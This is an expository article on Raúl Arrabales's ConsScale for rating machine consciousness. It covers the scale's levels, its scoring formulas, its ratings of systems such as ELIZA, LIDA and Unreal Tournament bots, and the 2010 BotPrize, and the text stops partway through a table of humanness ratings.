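# Raúl Arrabales's use of ConsScale to rate robots, software agents and video game characters

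## How ConsScale turns a list of abilities into a rating

ConsScale rates how far an artificial agent has the mental functions that people associate with consciousness, such as attention, emotion, planning and an understanding of other minds. An agent here is anything artificial that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a program on a network or a character in a video game. Raúl Arrabales Moreno, a computer scientist who usually publishes as Raúl Arrabales, developed the scale with Agapito Ledezma and Araceli Sanchis at Carlos III University of Madrid. They work in machine consciousness, a small branch of artificial intelligence whose researchers try to reproduce in machines some of what makes people conscious.

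Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis introduced the scale in May 2008 in *Criteria for Consciousness in Artificial Intelligent Agents*, which proposed an ordered list of levels for artificial agents. A second 2008 paper, *ConsScale* (Arrabales Moreno, Ledezma Espino and Sanchis de Miguel), explains why the Turing test would not do instead. In that test a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it, and the result gives no measure of an agent below the human level. The paper places most agents of the time between levels 2 and 4 of the scale, far below the human level.

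ConsScale covers only the functions of consciousness, meaning what consciousness does for a creature. Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2009) state in *Strategies for Measuring Machine Consciousness* that the scale does not account for the phenomenal side, which is what it is like to be that creature. They argue that researchers should first build and measure the functions, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the "easy problems" of consciousness, and will then be better placed to study subjective experience in machines. A high rating is evidence that an agent has many abilities, but not that it feels anything, even at a level with a name like "Self-Conscious".

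### The levels

ConsScale has 13 levels, numbered from -1 to 11. The bottom three have no skills and serve as reference points. At level -1 the agent has no clear boundary with its environment. At level 0 it has a body but no working senses or means of action. At level 1 it has sensors and actuators but no working connection between them. From level 2 upward, each level has its own cognitive skills, which Arrabales labels by level and position, so CS4,1 is the first skill of level 4.

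| Level | Name | A typical skill | Comparison with animals and children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reactive | Fixed reflexes | Virus |
| 3 | Adaptive | Learning new reflexes | Earthworm; baby of 1 month |
| 4 | Attentional | Learning by trial and error | Fish; baby of 5 months |
| 5 | Executive | Moving back and forth between tasks | Four-legged mammal; baby of 9 months |
| 6 | Emotional | Assessing its own overall state | Monkey; child of 1 year |
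| 7 | Self-Conscious | Recognising itself | Monkey; child of 18 months |
| 8 | Empathic | Modelling others as selves | Chimpanzee; child of 2 years |
| 9 | Social | Lying and cunning | Child of 4 years |
| 10 | Human-Like | Passing the Turing test | Adult human |
| 11 | Super-Conscious | Managing several streams of consciousness | None known |

Levels 6 to 9 follow four stages in which, according to the psychologist Michael Lewis, children acquire a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and to others. The stages are "I know" (level 6), "I know I know" (level 7), "I know you know" (level 8) and "I know you know I know" (level 9). Deliberate lying is at level 9 because a liar has to keep track of what the other party believes about the liar's own beliefs and intentions.

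A rater looks for both skills and architectural components, which are the parts an agent must contain. Arrabales Moreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Development of Consciousness in Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2011), lists the components by level: sensors, actuators and a link between them at level 2, memory at level 3, an attention mechanism at level 4, and so on up to a mechanism for representing the agent itself at level 7 and other agents at level 8. The skills are general descriptions, so a rater who wants to test for them has to translate them into observable behaviour in a particular setting.

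An agent holds a ConsScale level only if it meets that level and every level below it. Arrabales and colleagues illustrated this rule in 2008 with an agent that passes the behavioural test for level 7. The reference test for that level is the mirror test, in which an animal or robot has to recognise its own reflection. Passing it does not make the agent Self-Conscious on the scale, because the agent may still lack something required at level 3 or level 5.

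### From skills to a score

A rating consists of a level, a score and a cognitive profile. The ConsScale Quantitative Score, or CQS, is a number from 0 to 1000 that also gives credit for skills above the agent's level. The cognitive profile is a chart of how fully the agent meets each level. The score and the profile came after the first paper. Arrabales (2009) set out the mathematics of the score in *Establishing a Roadmap and Metrics for Conscious Machines Development*, and Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Source Code* gives the same formulas in the form the online calculator uses.

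The calculation has three steps. The rater begins by working out how fully the agent meets each level from 2 to 11:

Lᵢ = (n + 10 − Jᵢ)³ / 1000, or 0 if n = 0

Here *i* is the level, *n* is the number of that level's skills that the agent has, and Jᵢ is the number of skills the level contains. The result runs from 0 to 1. Next comes the Cumulative Level Score, or CLS, a sum over all the levels from 2 to 11 in which each level counts for less than the one below:

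CLS = the sum of (Lᵢ / (i − 1))²

The last step stretches this sum over the range from 0 to 1000:

CQS = (e^(CLS⁵ / 0.97062765) − 1) / 10

For example, an agent with every skill of levels 2 and 3 and none from higher levels has L₂ and L₃ equal to 1 and all the other values equal to 0. Its CLS is (1/1)² + (1/2)², which is 1.25. Raising this to the fifth power gives 3.052, and dividing by the constant gives 3.144. Raising *e* to that power gives about 23.2. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 10 gives a CQS of 2.22.

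The table gives the same result for every level, along with the number of skills in the two published lists, the 2009 version and version 3.

| Level | Skills in the 2009 version | Skills in version 3 | Most the level can add to the CLS | CQS when this level and all below it are complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 0.250 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 0.111 | 12.21 |
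| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.063 | 41.23 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 0.040 | 101.08 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | 0.028 | 200.03 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 0.020 | 341.45 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 0.016 | 524.54 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.012 | 745.74 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 1000.00 |

Most of the CLS comes from the low levels. Level 2, whose only skill is the fixed reflex, supplies 1 of the maximum 1.55. An agent with every other skill on the list but no reflexes would score about 0.005 out of 1000, and one that lacked only the two level 3 skills of the 2009 version would score about 4.5. Arrabales wanted the score to favour agents that follow the order of the levels, so that strength at levels 5 and 6 cannot make up for gaps lower down. If an agent has the lower-level skills, though, the small additions to the CLS at the top levels bring most of the points, because the final formula is steep. Completing level 4 raises the score by about 10, while completing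 level 11 raises it by 254, even though it adds only 0.01 to the CLS.

Within a level, the first formula depends only on how many skills are missing. As long as the agent has at least one skill, one missing skill always gives 0.729 and two always give 0.512, whether the level has five skills or ten. An agent with one of five skills therefore gets the same 0.216 as an agent with six of ten, which fits poorly with Arrabales's aim of a measure that does not depend on the size of the level. The score rises more steeply with each added skill because Arrabales holds that skills reinforce one another. That may well be true of minds, but the formulas use only counts of skills, so the ratings do not measure this synergy, which is an assumption built into the score. For the same reason, a score of 200 does not mean twice as much of anything as a score of 100.

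The level and the score can also rank agents differently. Arrabales suggests that a reader can infer an agent's level from its score. A score of 2.83, for example, indicates level 3 because it lies between 2.22 and 12.21. This works for agents that fill the levels more or less in order. However, the same paper compares an agent A, which does well at levels 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 but falls short at level 4, with an agent B, which completes only levels 2, 3 and 4. The level rule places A at level 3 and B at level 4. If A has all the skills of the five levels where it does well and none at level 4, the formulas give it a score of about 17.3, which would indicate level 4, while B scores 12.21.

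The cognitive profile makes such cases visible by plotting the Lᵢ values side by side, usually on a radar chart with one axis per level. Agent A's chart would have a notch at level 4. Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis introduced the chart in *Assessing and Characterizing the Cognitive Power of Machine Consciousness Implementations* (2009) because a single score does not show this kind of detail. In their example, a level 3 agent with some skills from higher levels scores 3.77, compared with 2.22 for a pure level 3 agent, and only the chart shows where the extra points come from. They compared the chart to a clock face, with the levels running clockwise, and judged that most machine consciousness systems of the day had got no further than three o'clock.

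### Two lists of skills

A rating depends on which list of skills the rater used. The 2009 version has 44 skills, and version 3, which Arrabales Moreno sets out in the thesis, has 48. Version 3 adds one skill to each of levels 5, 6, 7 and 8, all about integrated perceptions or inner imagery. It also moves the ability to adapt the environment to the agent's needs from level 10 to level 9. The change with the largest effect moves five skills from level 4 to level 3: selecting relevant information from the senses, selecting it from memory, selecting among possible actions, judging objects or events as good or bad, and choosing what to store.

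Suppose an agent has reflexes (CS2,1), can learn new ones (CS3,1) and uses information about its own body to adapt its responses (CS3,2), but has no other skills. Under the 2009 version, it has every skill required for levels 2 and 3, so it is a level 3 agent with a CQS of 2.22. Under version 3, it has only two of the seven level 3 skills, so it drops to level 2. L₃ falls to 0.125 and the CQS to about 0.19, barely above the 0.18 of an agent with reflexes alone. Because the same agent can receive such different ratings, a score published without its version is hard to interpret, and scores from different versions should not be compared.

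The move also means that the levels no longer quite match their descriptions. In the thesis, level 4 is still called Attentional and still includes the attention mechanism that picks out particular contents, although the skills of selecting relevant information now belong to level 3.

### Why the levels come in this order

The order of the levels strongly affects the rating, so it needs a justification. ConsScale's designers based it on the evolution of animals and the development of children. Arrabales traces several progressions through the scale. In perception and action, sensing comes first, followed by adaptation, attention, switching between tasks, planning and imagination. In emotion, an agent first has emotions, then feelings that represent them, then an awareness of those feelings, and finally the ability to fake emotions.

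In 2008, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues acknowledged that artificial agents can be built in endless ways while the scale follows a single path, so one could object that a given function belongs at a different level. They replied that human evolution is the most advanced known example of "building a conscious agent", and that the scale is based on its main stages. Living things generally do things before they understand them; people, for example, learn to speak before they learn grammar. The researchers also argued that imagination would be useless to an agent that could not yet explore its surroundings or adapt to them. For these reasons, they left "hybrid" levels out of the scale.

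This argument is reasonable for a designer deciding what to build next, and Arrabales offers the scale partly as a roadmap for that purpose, while granting that other roadmaps are possible. It is a weaker reason to give a lower rating to an existing agent whose abilities were developed in a different order. A chess program calculates long sequences of moves, which is a level 4 skill, without any sense of its own body, which is a level 3 skill. That combination would be very strange in an animal, but it isn't strange in a program.

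Arrabales Moreno's thesis gives the levels a somewhat firmer basis by mapping which skills depend on which. For example, self-recognition requires an accurate and up-to-date map of one's own body. No skill depends on one from a higher level, but this is a weaker condition than the level rule, under which an agent needs every skill from every lower level to reach a given level. Arrabales Moreno notes that in many pairs of skills, neither depends on the other. Several orders would therefore fit the same dependencies. He accepts that the levels are open to debate and that nobody has rigorously demonstrated the evolutionary account of consciousness behind them. He also concedes that the scale would misjudge any form of consciousness radically unlike the human one, but responds that most work on machine consciousness tries to imitate the human brain anyway.

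## Rating existing robots and programs, and the online calculator

A rater has to decide which skills an agent has before applying the formulas, and Arrabales offers two ways to do this. In a standard evaluation, the rater inspects a working agent's program or machinery for the architectural components, then designs and runs a test for each cognitive skill in one particular setting, such as a video game. In a simplified rating, the rater infers the components and skills from a description of the system, without any tests. This can take only seconds, and it works even for an unbuilt design.

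On his website, Conscious Robots, Arrabales describes the standard evaluation as accurate but laborious and the simplified rating as easy but inaccurate. He calls the simplified result a "vast approximation" that is probably too optimistic, and asks people to use the standard evaluation for working agents. The optimism is understandable, since a description usually covers what a system should do and not where it fails. The standard evaluation also has two safeguards that the simplified one lacks. First, the rater looks inside the agent, which Arrabales and colleagues recommended in 2009 because a programmer can script behaviour that merely looks conscious. Second, the rater should, where possible, design the tests for higher skills so that an agent cannot pass them without most of the lower ones.

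The quick method takes little effort and can also compare agents built for different settings. Tests only make sense within a given domain, and Arrabales points out that this is true even of the Turing test, which covers only conversation. A standard evaluation therefore allows precise comparisons only between agents built for the same setting, as he concedes in the thesis. Rating a chat program, a robot and a game character on one scale requires the quick method, although it is less accurate. Arrabales used it for all the example ratings on the website and for the comparison of systems in the thesis.

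### The online calculator

Both methods end in the same arithmetic, which the website's calculator does for the user. *ConsScale Generic Calculator* (Arrabales, 2016) has two forms. The first has 15 boxes for architectural components, from a body and sensors up to a mechanism for running several streams of consciousness. The second has 48 boxes, one for each skill in version 3. As the user ticks them, the page shows the level that the components suggest, the ConsScale level, the CLS, the CQS and a chart of the cognitive profile. Buttons load the profile of a pure level 3 agent as a starting point, clear the forms and produce a full report of the rating.

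A second calculator, Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Calculator for First-Person Shooter Video Game Bots*, has the same buttons and also takes the components as input, but the user ticks behavioural patterns instead of general skills. These patterns are things an observer can see a bot do in the game.

Both calculators rely on the user's judgement and do not test the system being rated. They give the score to two decimal places whether that judgement is a guess from a design document or the result of a long series of tests.

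The calculators have probably gone offline. A stored copy of the shooter-game page dates from March 2026, but by August 2026 the link to the ConsScale pages in Conscious Robots' *ConsScale. A Scale for Measuring Machine Consciousness* led to an address containing "discontinued-resource". The changed link doesn't prove that every page is gone, and the loss would be small because Arrabales released the source code and the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

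Anyone who still has a copy of a calculator can get the wrong level by entering the skill codes from the website's example ratings. Those ratings use the 2009 version of ConsScale, while both calculators use version 3, in which many of the same codes stand for different skills. For example, the game character that Arrabales rated at level 3 would come out at level 2.

### The website's five ratings

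On the website, Arrabales rated three working systems and two designs. In the thesis, he rated four of them again under version 3 and replaced the game character with a later one.

| System | State when rated | Website, 2009 version | Thesis, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Working program | Level 2, 0.18 | Level 2, 0.19 |
| CERA-CRANIUM Adaptive-Bot | Working bot | Level 3, 2.69 | – |
| CC-Bot2 | Working bot | – | Level 2, 0.51 |
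| Functional imagination on CRONOS/SIMNOS | Working system | Level 4, 12.24 | Level 4, 12.37 |
| LIDA | Design, not fully built | Level 6, 101.36 | Level 6, 102.27 |
| Haikonen's architecture | Design, not fully built | Level 6, 114.16 | Level 6, 114.39 |

ELIZA is the simplest of them. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it in 1966 as one of the first programs to hold a typed conversation. It looks for keywords in what the user types and uses a script to turn them into a reply. Arrabales intends the scale for pure software too, so he credits even a program like this with a body, sensors and means of action. In Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, he explains that sending a message counts in the same way as a physical action.

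Arrabales credits ELIZA with five skills: reflexes (CS2,1), selecting relevant information from the senses and from memory and selecting among possible actions (CS4,1 to CS4,3), and accurate report (CS9,3). In the 2009 version, level 4 has ten skills and level 9 has four, so the formulas give:

L₂ = (1 + 10 − 1)³ / 1000 = 1

L₄ = (3 + 10 − 10)³ / 1000 = 0.027

L₉ = (1 + 10 − 4)³ / 1000 = 0.343

CLS = (1/1)² + (0.027/3)² + (0.343/8)² = 1.0019

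CQS = 0.18

A purely reactive agent also scores 0.18. The level 9 skill has little effect because the second formula divides L₉ by 8 and squares the result, which adds less than 0.002 to the CLS. At the bottom of the scale, that raises the score by about 0.003 points. If ELIZA could learn new reflexes and sense its own state, the two level 3 skills it lacks, its score would rise to about 2.28.

Arrabales defends this result. He argues that ELIZA is not cognitively advanced, however well it forms its sentences, unless a suitable combination of lower abilities has produced the content it reports. This conclusion is sensible, but it makes the credit for CS9,3, "accurate report of mental content", look generous, because a program that rearranges keywords has very little mental content to report.

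Arrabales's generosity in crediting ELIZA with CS9,3 barely changes its score. He also credits Pentti Haikonen's architecture with this skill, but there it adds about 4.9 points, roughly 1,800 times as much as for ELIZA, because the last formula is so steep. Doubtful credits therefore matter most for the two highest-scoring systems, which nobody had fully built.

The Adaptive-Bot plays the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004* and runs on CERA-CRANIUM, Arrabales's own control architecture. He credits it with all the skills of levels 2 and 3, six of the ten at level 4 and two of the five at level 5. These skills give a CLS of 1.2625 and a CQS of about 2.62, not the 2.69 on the website. One more skill at level 6 or level 9 would produce 2.69, so Arrabales may have left a skill off the list or ticked one too many in the calculator. The FAQ has the same list and score. The error does not affect the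 bot's level, and the other four scores match their skill lists to within 0.01.

Hugo Gravato Marques and Owen Holland built the third working system. Their "functional imagination" lets the robot CRONOS, or its simulation SIMNOS, try out actions internally, predict what its senses would register, and so choose better actions. Arrabales credits it with every skill up to level 4 and one from level 7, the use of imagined states in planning. The level 7 skill adds only about 0.02 to the 12.21 points of an agent with just the skills up to level 4. Arrabales calls the system promising because, he says, it could score much higher if it could also switch between tasks, a level 5 skill. That skill alone would raise the score only to about 12.9, and the system would need all five level 5 skills to pass 41.

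LIDA and Haikonen's architecture are general plans for a mind. Stan Franklin and Bernard Baars based LIDA mainly on global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes compete for a place in working memory and attention selects what becomes conscious. Haikonen's architecture uses networks of artificial neurons that learn associations between signals. Arrabales credits both with every skill up to level 6, including feelings and the ability to generalise lessons from one task to another. He also credits LIDA with one level 7 skill, and Haikonen's architecture with four level 7 skills and CS9,3.

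One of those four is self-recognition. But the website's list of components for Haikonen's architecture has no mechanism for representing the self, which defines level 7, or for accurate report, which belongs to level 9. Arrabales writes that the machine would have to be built and tested to find out whether it can develop a model of itself. The formulas count skills on the assumption that the components are present, so the score of 114.16 includes about 13 points for abilities that the listed components do not support.

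### The ratings in the thesis

Arrabales Moreno's second set of ratings, from 2011, allows a rough check on the first. The four systems in both sets kept the same levels, and their scores changed by less than one point, but their lists of skills changed more. LIDA has one skill above level 6 on the website and five in the thesis, where Arrabales Moreno also credits it with representing how the self relates to perception, action and feelings, and with modelling others as selves. The number of skills above level 4 credited to functional imagination rose from one to six.

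These changes cannot be due to version 3, because all the added skills were already in the 2009 version. Arrabales Moreno evidently judged the same systems differently the second time. The scores hardly changed because the formulas give little weight to scattered skills above an agent's level.

The new judgement of LIDA is also hard to reconcile with the text of the thesis. Arrabales Moreno, citing Franklin, writes there that LIDA would still need specific modules for the various aspects of a self-conscious self. The credit must therefore refer to what LIDA might do one day, which follows the quick method's stated rule that a system that develops over time receives the level it could reach at the end of its development.

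Arrabales and Jorge Muñoz entered CC-Bot2, a later CERA-CRANIUM bot, in the 2010 BotPrize. Its low rating comes almost entirely from the new list of skills in version 3. It has six of the seven level 3 skills on that list, but it is rated level 2 because it cannot choose what to store in memory. The 2009 version places that skill at level 4, so under that version CC-Bot2 would be at level 3 with a CQS of 2.62, the same score that the Adaptive-Bot's listed skills give.

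The thesis scores also follow a slightly different formula from the one in the Conscious Robots source code. The number 10 in the first formula is the size of the largest level in the 2009 version. The largest level in version 3 has eight skills, and replacing 10 with 8 and 1000 with 512 reproduces the scores of ELIZA, CC-Bot2, functional imagination and LIDA to within 0.01. A complete level still counts as 1, but a partly complete one counts for less than it does in the source code's formula, which would give CC-Bot2 0.69 instead of 0.51 and LIDA 105.03 instead of 102.27.

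The printed score for Haikonen's architecture, 114.39, matches neither formula. Its listed skills give 105.74 with the thesis's method, and 114.39 would require six skills at level 7, but the list has only five. These discrepancies don't change any system's level, but they mean that the decimals and small differences in score, such as the one between LIDA and Haikonen's architecture, are not very reliable.

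Arrabales Moreno acknowledges that a rater can interpret a general skill in very different ways. For CC-Bot2, selecting among possible actions means not shooting at walls while it flees from an enemy. For the robot with functional imagination, it could mean preparing only those arm movements that go towards the object it has to knock over. The second may take far more work to build, but both get the same tick. The ratings also don't reflect whether a system can use a skill in only one setting or in many.

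Each skill must also be marked as either present or absent. Arrabales Moreno mentions a robot that recognises itself in a mirror 70 percent of the time, and deciding whether it has the skill of self-recognition would be arbitrary. He suggests partial credit, but the ratings in the thesis do not use it.

Arrabales Moreno concludes from the profiles that the main models of machine consciousness fit the order of the levels, in that their higher skills need the lower ones but not vice versa. The evidence for this is thin, because the same person wrote the list of skills, put it in order and decided, without tests, which skills each system had. Someone who believes that feelings require every skill at levels 3 to 5 will naturally credit a design that includes feelings with those skills. ELIZA and CC-Bot2, the two programs whose limits were best known, both lack some level 3 skills but have higher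 ones. Arrabales Moreno calls profiles like ELIZA's atypical and suggests that they can reveal a narrow design or behaviour scripted to fool a test.

### Working agents and designs

The individual ratings agree with the 2008 estimate by Arrabales Moreno and colleagues that, "to our best knowledge", most agents stood between levels 2 and 4. In their other paper that year, Arrabales and colleagues added that most "belief, desire, intention" agents could count as level 3. In this common design, a program keeps explicit records of the information it treats as true and its goals. They left open whether any agent fully reached level 5, but believed that existing technology made it possible.

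The 2009 estimate of three o'clock on the cognitive profile gives the same range, because levels 2, 3 and 4 are in the first quarter of the chart. Arrabales and colleagues based the estimate on what they called "a rough analysis". Neither they nor the 2008 papers listed ratings of individual agents to support it.

All the working systems in the table fall within this range, and both designs lie above it. Scores jump from about 12 points to more than 100, with nothing at level 5. Some of this gap may be real, since Franklin, Baars and Haikonen set out to cover a whole mind, while Marques and Holland deliberately built a minimal system to study one ability. But a design can reach level 6 just by including plans for emotions, switching between tasks and a map of the body, without any test of whether they work.

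Someone would have to rate a system as a design and then test the finished version to find out how much of the gap is due to optimism. Arrabales did not do this for any of the systems in the table. He writes that the ratings of unfinished models still need to be confirmed by a standard evaluation, and in the thesis he expects the implementations to score well only in the lower part of the chart when tested. This suggests that he did not think machines had already reached level 6. The level 6 ratings are best read as descriptions of what the designers hoped to build.

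In a March 2010 journal paper, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues wrote that ConsScale estimates an agent's "potential" degree of consciousness, and they called the score "orientative", meaning a rough guide. *The Cognitive Development of Machine Consciousness Implementations*, published in a journal that December, applies a revised version of the scale to several models.

The ratings would be more convincing if independent raters had repeated them. Arrabales developed the scale, built both bots in the table and had worked with Haikonen at Nokia's research centre in Helsinki and with Holland at the University of Sussex. For Haikonen's architecture, he does refer readers to a discussion of the rating by Trung Doan, who had earlier suggested the radar chart to the team. Drawing on Doan, he writes that a concept of self might emerge in Haikonen's machine as it builds its own private picture of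 the world. If so, the architecture could rise to level 7, but only testing a complete machine would show whether it does.

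## Adapting the scale to characters in shooter games

ConsScale's general skills are too vague to use directly as tests. For example, one of the level 3 skills in version 3 is selecting relevant information from the senses (CS3,3). Relevance depends on the task, so a robot clearing a table and a bot in a gunfight should ignore different things. Arrabales and colleagues use the term "instantiation" for adapting the scale to a particular setting. In 2009, they illustrated it with bots in first-person shooters, games played from the viewpoint of an armed character.

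### From skills to behaviour

Adapting the scale begins with a list of what the agent can perceive and do. The team chose *Unreal Tournament 2004* and its deathmatch mode, in which players compete to kill the most opponents until someone reaches a set number of kills or time runs out. The 2012 chapter *ConsScale FPS* lists five kinds of object that a bot can perceive: players, obstacles, weapons, ammunition and health packs. The bot has seven actions: move, jump, run, turn, damage, fire and send chat messages.

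Arrabales Moreno explains in the thesis that a software library called Pogamut gives a bot information that already has a meaning, such as the location of a weapon, while a robot would have to work this out from raw sensor readings. This lets researchers concentrate on higher-level control, but it also weakens the idea that higher skills depend on lower ones. In 2012, Arrabales granted that such dependencies may matter less in games, where higher skills don't really depend on sensing and moving in the physical world, though he still thinks designers should respect them.

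The rater then restates each skill in terms of the game and describes a behavioural pattern (BP) that would count as evidence of it. For example, CS3,3 is restated as ignoring sensory input that is not critical to the current task. In the matching pattern, BP3,3, a bot in a firefight ignores ammunition that it has noticed but does not need. The table gives an example for each level from 2 to 9, in version 3 numbering.

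| Skill | In game terms | Behavioural pattern |
|---|---|---|
| CS2,1 | Reflexes | Backs away after bumping into another bot or an object |
| CS3,5 | Choosing what to recall from memory | When short of ammunition, goes straight to the nearest pack it has seen before |
| CS4,1 | Learning by trial and error | Starts treating a friend as an enemy when the friend attacks it |
| CS5,1 to CS5,3 | Switching between tasks, pursuing several goals and judging progress towards them | Leaves a fight to find a health pack, then resumes the attack; repeats strategies that work |
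| CS6,1 to CS6,3 | Assessing its own overall state, adapting to it and representing it | Avoids all risk, as if scared, when its health is very low and there are no health packs |
| CS7,7 | Using objects in the game as tools | Uses a box or barrel as an improvised shield |
| CS8,1 | Modelling other players as having intentions | Predicts an enemy's escape route and blocks it |
| CS9,1 | Developing Machiavellian strategies | Prepares an ambush |

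Using a weapon or vehicle does not count as tool use, because the game supplies these abilities. This rule is sensible, but Arrabales does not apply it everywhere. He treats running in one direction while shooting in another as the behavior that shows a character keeps an accurate map of its own body (CS6,4), although a shooter's standard controls let any player do this. It is also unclear whether the seven actions are enough for the shield at level 7, since they do not include picking up or pushing an object.

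Once the patterns are ready, the rater watches the bot play and ticks the ones that appear, for instance in the shooter-game calculator from Conscious Robots. The rater also checks the bot's program for pre-programmed routines. In their slides for the 2009 paper, Arrabales and colleagues add a step that turns each pattern into a specific test. The published patterns are only examples and don't specify how often a bot has to back away from a wall, or how directly it has to run to a health pack, to earn credit.

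The slides also give scores for three bots under the 2009 version. The Reactive-Bot has a CQS of 0.18, the Adaptive-Bot 2.22 and the Attentional-Bot 2.38. The Attentional-Bot's L₄ is 0.216, which corresponds to six of the ten level 4 skills, so it is still at level 3 despite its name.

### An invented firefight

In an invented example, a bot runs along a corridor, bumps into a pillar and backs away. When an opponent comes into view, the bot immediately turns and fires. It chases the opponent past a box of ammunition without picking it up. When its health runs low, it stops fighting, goes straight to a health pack in a side room that it could not see from the corridor, and returns to attack the same opponent. The opponent heads for the exit, but the bot takes a different path and gets there first.

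An observer could mark two criteria as met with some confidence. Backing away is evidence of a reflex (BP2,1), particularly if the bot does it every time. A reflex is a fixed response by definition, so it doesn't matter that a programmer wrote it. The long chase is evidence of behaviour directed at a specific target (BP4,2).

The other items need inspection. Opening fire on sight (BP3,1) and looking for a health pack when hurt (BP3,2) should both be learned, and a single fight cannot show whether they were. Running past the ammunition fits BP3,3 only if the bot noticed it and already had enough. The trip to the side room suggests that the bot chose to store the location of the health pack (BP3,7) and recall it later (BP3,5), but a programmer could have entered the location in advance.

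The bot's return to the fight fits the shared pattern for CS5,1 to CS5,3. It shows that the bot can switch between tasks, but not that it judges its progress towards several goals. Cutting off the escape fits BP8,1, but a bot following a simple rule to head for the nearest exit whenever an opponent flees would look the same.

If we take the scene at face value, the bot has five of the seven level 3 skills, so L₃ is (5 + 10 − 7)³ / 1000, or 0.512. If inspection ruled out all five, L₃ would be 0. The bot would be at level 2 in either case, because it has not shown that it can discard unsuitable actions or tell friends from enemies, but its cognitive profile would be very different in the two cases.

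### Problems with inferring skills from play

Shooting on sight shows why the inspection matters. It stands for CS3,1, the ability to acquire new responses autonomously, yet it is one of the easiest behaviours to script. CC-Bot2 may have benefited from this. Arrabales credits it with CS3,1 in his thesis, but in a 2012 chapter about the bot he describes attention as the only major cognitive skill it used and leaves reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to future versions.

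Reading the code helps with this problem, but finding a pre-programmed routine isn't enough to decide whether a bot has a skill. Arrabales describes bots as normally having ready-made basic behaviours, with a higher layer of the program choosing among them. For a skill that involves learning, the rater therefore has to find out whether experience changes the bot's choices. For a skill such as ignoring useless ammunition, a fixed rule might be enough. Arrabales does not explain which skills a fixed rule can satisfy.

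It can also be hard to tell which skill a behaviour demonstrates. The thesis has only 37 patterns for the 48 skills, so some skills share a pattern. If a rater sees a bot resume a fight and credits it with all three skills that share that pattern, its L₅ is 0.343. Crediting it with task switching alone gives 0.125. Five of the eight level 7 skills share the pattern that the bot's behaviour indicates a sense of self, which mostly restates the skills. Arrabales Moreno suggests variants of the mirror test as evidence, but says they are difficult to set up in a shooter.

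Even skills with separate patterns can look alike. If a character goes straight to a pack it remembers, that is evidence both that it chooses what to recall (CS3,5) and that it chooses what to store (CS3,7). CC-Bot2's level in the thesis depends on telling these two skills apart, which an observer could hardly have done.

Levels 4 and 5 overlap in a similar way. Leaving a fight to fetch ammunition and then returning is an example of basic planning at level 4 (CS4,4), while doing the same for a health pack is an example of task switching at level 5. In the thesis, Arrabales Moreno's example for level 4 is instead collecting health packs until the bot is fully healed. This separates the two levels more clearly, but the 2012 chapter uses the ammunition example again.

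The patterns for the four skills that version 3 added at levels 5 to 8 describe internal processes rather than behaviour. For CS7,8, the bot has to play an internal "movie" of what is happening around it and use this to make decisions. An observer might notice better decisions, but would have to inspect the bot's internal workings to find the movie.

Arrabales and colleagues warned in 2009 that observers also tend to see mental states in bots that have none, because people are so used to attributing such states to others. They recommended protocols such as BotPrize, a competition in which judges play against humans and bots and try to tell them apart. The judges have a reason to be sceptical, since any opponent may be a machine. But their verdict covers a player's whole performance and does not identify particular skills. Arrabales wrote in 2012 that designers need more specific feedback.

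Asking the judges about individual patterns does not solve the problem either. BotPrize judges told Arrabales that the patterns were interesting and appropriate but mostly hard to judge, and that the subtler ones were especially difficult to judge while playing and fighting. A rater who only watches should find this easier, and the team's test set-up included a spectator's copy of the game.

A single standard evaluation describes only one stage of a bot's development, so the rating may become outdated if the bot learns. Arrabales and colleagues acknowledge that the same bot can have different profiles at different times, and suggest using the scale to follow its progress. Repeated ratings would also help to distinguish learned behavior from scripted behavior, because a bot that starts shooting on sight only after several matches has probably learned to do so.

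Finally, the game limits which skills a bot can show. In 2009, Arrabales and colleagues wrote that testing levels 9 and 10 satisfactorily would require an extremely complex environment, like the real world, and in 2012 Arrabales added level 11 to these. To match the level 11 pattern, a bot must hold several complex conversations in the game's chat and pass the Turing test in all of them while fighting effectively. At level 9, an ambush is easy to see, but it does not show that the bot reasoned about what its victim believes, because the bot could be following a script to hide behind a door.

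Arrabales replies that nobody expects such advanced skills in a shooter, so a bot can be convincing without reaching level 9. This is a good answer for game designers, but it helps less with measuring the agent itself, because a bot with these skills would have little chance to show them and could be rated too low.

Deathmatch also makes some skills much lower on the scale hard to test, because all the other players are opponents. The patterns include sparing friends at level 3, recognising that a friend has become an enemy at level 4 and fighting as a group at level 8. A rater can test part of the level 3 skill by checking whether the bot chooses the best health packs, but would need a team game to test the rest properly.

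## What the ratings of competition bots showed

In *ConsScale FPS*, Arrabales and colleagues rated the three best bots from the 2010 BotPrize. They expected bots with more of the scale's skills to seem more human. They could check this because the contest's judges had already scored the same bots on how human they seemed.

### How BotPrize judged bots

Philip Hingston of Edith Cowan University in Australia first ran the contest in 2008. Each match had three players: a judge, a bot and a second person who was only trying to win. The judge had to work out which opponent was the person. Hingston explained in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (2009) that this tests the ability to appear human, and that being intelligent is only one way to do that, so he would not have claimed that a bot that passed was intelligent. In 2009, according to MIT Technology Review, a bot had to fool at least 80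 percent of the judges to win the main prize, and none did.

In 2010, the organisers put the bots and people into the same deathmatch and made judging part of the game. In *Botprize 2010*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen describe three one-hour sessions of four matches each, with five competing bots, six or seven human judges and one or two of the bots that come with *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Each judge had a gun with two kinds of shot that looked identical, one for tagging bots and one for tagging people. A correct tag killed the opponent and earned the judge 10 points, while a wrong one killed the judge and lost the judge 10 points. Arrabales Moreno adds that players had random names and that judges could tag each opponent only once per match.

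A player's humanness rating was the share of the human judges' tags that labeled it "human". According to Arrabales and Muñoz, a bot needed more than 50 percent to pass. Eleven teams entered in 2010, and no bot passed.

| Player | "Human" tags | Humanness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people | – | 35.5% to 80.0% |
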